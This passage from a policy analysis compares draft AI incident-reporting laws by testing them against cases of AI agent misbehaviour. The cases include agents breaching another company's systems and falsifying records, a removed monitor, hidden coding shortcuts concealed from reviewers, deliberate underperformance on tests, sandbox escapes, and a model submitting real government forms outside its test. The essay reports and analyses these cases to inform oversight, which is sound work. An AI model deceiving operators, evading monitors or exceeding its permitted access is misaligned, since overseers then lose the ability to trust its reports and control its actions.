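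A regulator would probably most want to hear about the Hugging Face breach, the removed monitor and the open breach. The enacted clause clearly covers none of them. Without the risk condition, the clause would cover the removed monitor. On the better reading, it would also cover the Hugging Face breach, because of the false entries in OpenAI's records. It would still not cover the open breach, because the agent deceived nobody.

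OpenAI's proposal is the only draft with no unclear entries. Its trigger is whether an agent got into another company's systems and reached its customers' data, which a company can establish without deciding what the agent intended. But the proposal leaves out both cases in which the developer is the only victim, and outsiders are least likely to discover those.

An undisguised breach can easily fall outside all the narrow drafts, as a real incident shows. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised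 its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Neither version of the state clause would have required that report, because the model is not known to have deceived Anthropic. OpenAI's definition would not have required it either, since submitting a public form bypasses no security. The FRONTIER Act would cover the episode only if it counted as a loss of control, and Moran's bill might depend on whether a model can have "unauthorized access" to a public website. The standard proposed by Arnold and Llerena most clearly covers it, because the behaviour was unexpected and the test had failed to keep the model away from a real government service.

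All six drafts have another gap because they rely on the company that developed or modified the model to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build on them. They cite work at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models, run locally, could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself between devices. A developer cannot see what someone else's downloaded copy is doing, so it would usually have nothing to report.

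### Routine cases that the wider drafts sweep in

None of the six cases is clearly outside Moran's bill. The concealed shortcut is reportable because the agent deceived an operator and the category has no risk condition. Such behaviour is common. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran a million coding tasks a year and agents hid a shortcut in one of every thousand, the developer would have to send the Secretary of Commerce 1,000 reports a year, each within seven days.

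Removing the risk condition from the state clause creates a milder version of the same problem. Many ordinary coding lies become reportable if the company's "controls" include the usual human review of an agent's code, because a lie told to get bad code past that review subverts a control. Most of these lies are not reportable if "controls" means only safeguards against a model exceeding its limits.

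A wide trigger could do the most damage in the case of suspicious reasoning. Moran's bill requires some sign of an attempt to deceive, and an agent that considers switching off its log but leaves it on has made no such attempt. The near-miss category might still apply if the agent's decision to leave the log on counts as a reason unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

If companies had to report such passages individually, they would have a reason to train models not to write them. Google's training accident showed how much evidence such training can destroy. A drafter who wants overseers to keep this evidence should exclude reasoning that a model didn't act on from any trigger that carries a deadline or a penalty.

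The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. Its evaluation exception applies only to deception, so nothing exempts a loss of control during a test. This helps with the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI could not argue that a hacking test was exempt. But researchers also build mock sandboxes inside real ones to see whether a model will try to get out. If every escape counts as a loss of control, the developer has to report each one. Congress could avoid this by exempting escapes in which the model stays inside the environment built for the test.

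### What the deception clause adds to loss of control

If the law requires developers to report a loss of control even when it causes no harm, a deception clause still matters for lies that leave the developer in control, such as the invented agent's lie about its log. The clause can also cover a false account that the monitor detects immediately and a model that deliberately scores badly on a test.

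The FRONTIER Act would rarely reach these cases, because its deception clause keeps the risk condition. Deceptions are most likely to meet that condition when a model does something dangerous while nobody can see it, and a developer would probably have to report those as a loss of control anyway. The clause therefore adds little, since it tends to miss the deceptions that the loss-of-control trigger doesn't already cover.

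Listing loss of control separately weakens the case for the risk condition. The deception clause can then be limited to lies about safeguards, and a clause that narrow has little need of a further test of catastrophic risk. In the three states, deception is the only event on the list that involves no harm, so the clause has to cover every kind of misbehaviour, and lawmakers have some reason to fear that it will become too broad.

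### Amendments since September 2026

California had not amended its clause by early December 2026, and New York and Illinois appear not to have amended theirs either. OpenAI's request reached Sacramento in the final days of the legislative session. The AI laws that Governor Newsom signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law changes which incidents a developer must report.

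Newsom's executive order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order led to the November recommendations. Their wider reporting duty and 48-hour deadline still need legislation. CalMatters reported that the recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

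The federal executive may act sooner. Hoefer writes that in October a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its designers will face the same choices as a legislature.

### Purpose, effect and failed attempts

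A trigger can depend on what the model was trying to do or on what happened. For break-ins, what happened is the better test, because server records may show within hours that an agent entered a system without permission. Working out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face took an outside inquiry.

Deception is harder to define, because a test based on effect alone would count every important mistake as a lie. A law could instead define the falsehood by its subject, and require a report when a model makes a false statement or record about whether a safeguard is working or about its own breach of a limit. The removed monitor and the invented agent's missing log would both qualify, and nobody would have to establish a motive. The concealed shortcut would qualify only if the agent had broken a limit to take it. The rule would also cover some honest errors, such as an agent mistakenly reporting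 that its log was running, but a developer should want to know about those too.

Failed attempts should count, but requiring companies to report every one would produce too many reports, which is also a risk with Moran's bill. The bill's category on stolen weights offers a useful filter: it covers an attempted theft only if the developer reasonably assesses that it had a "credible prospect" of success. Applied to deception, that test would exclude a crude lie that any routine check would expose, but include one caught only because a single reviewer happened to notice it. The company would still have to use judgement, but assessing a safeguard it knows well is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

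### A short notice followed by a fuller report

Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a quick report would hinder containment of an incident, the law could require just a simple notice at first. The company would give a thorough account once it had resolved the incident, or when officials asked for one. Moran's bill works similarly, with initial and supplementary reports. The FRONTIER Act only allows a developer to amend its report, although the Under Secretary could require further contents by regulation.

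With two stages, a law could also make the false statement alone trigger the notice, and require a full report if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It makes more sense to assess that risk after an investigation than before anyone outside the company knows that something happened.

In the hypothetical agent's case, a reviewer found the false sentence on 6 March. A 48-hour deadline would require the company to notify the state by 8 March. Under California's current wording, the company could argue that it had until 4 April.

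This arrangement also eases a disagreement over how quickly companies should report. The November recommendations would give them 48 hours, while Arnold and Llerena think companies could report many events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face, on a more relaxed timetable. Writing a few lines within 48 hours would hardly distract engineers from containing an attack, and companies could report the rest on the relaxed timetable.

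The fuller report should explain how the company detected the event, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it changed before restarting. But a company may not be the best judge of its own failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that existing regimes do not reliably ensure independent investigation, and that the European rules do not require an external one. For the most serious incidents, the agency would need the power to order an outside inquiry or carry out its own.

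### Tiers of severity

A single trigger has to be narrow enough to justify the most burdensome report it can lead to. With several reporting tiers, as Arnold and Llerena propose, each tier can have a trigger suited to the work its reports require.

The six cases fall fairly easily into three groups. An attack still under way against another company, as at Hugging Face in July, calls for an immediate warning to the victim and the authorities. The removed monitor and the open breach call for a short notice within days. Concealed shortcuts, provoked deceptions and suspicious reasoning could go into a periodic total. The developer with 1,000 hidden shortcuts a year would then report one total each quarter, and officials could still see if the rate doubled after a new model arrived.

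The weak point is the boundary between tiers, because a company that doesn't want to send a notice can classify the event as routine. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, and tiers alone would leave them much of that discretion. An agency could limit it by asking for a random sample of the cases behind each total. If 30 sampled "shortcuts" included three disabled logs, officials would know the company was using the lowest tier for events that belonged in a higher one.

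### Who can revise the list

Any wording a legislature chooses will probably prove wrong in places. Unless California treats a new trigger as urgent, it would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face breach. METR estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it could double about five times over that year and a half.

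Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add new kinds of reportable event by rulemaking, but not remove kinds that yield no useful reports. The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section does not mention the list of incidents. It lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the computing and revenue thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, so officials could narrow the law's coverage but would need Congress to widen it.

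If an agency had this power, companies would have to keep up with a changing list, and officials under pressure could narrow it. If California's Office of Emergency Services had held the power in August 2026, it might have written its view of the Hugging Face breach into a rule. Arnold and Llerena want the authority to be narrowly scoped for the sake of flexibility and clarity. A legislature could go further and fix a minimum list in the statute, including lies about safeguards and losses of control. The agency could then add to the list and publish worked examples, but remove only its own additions.
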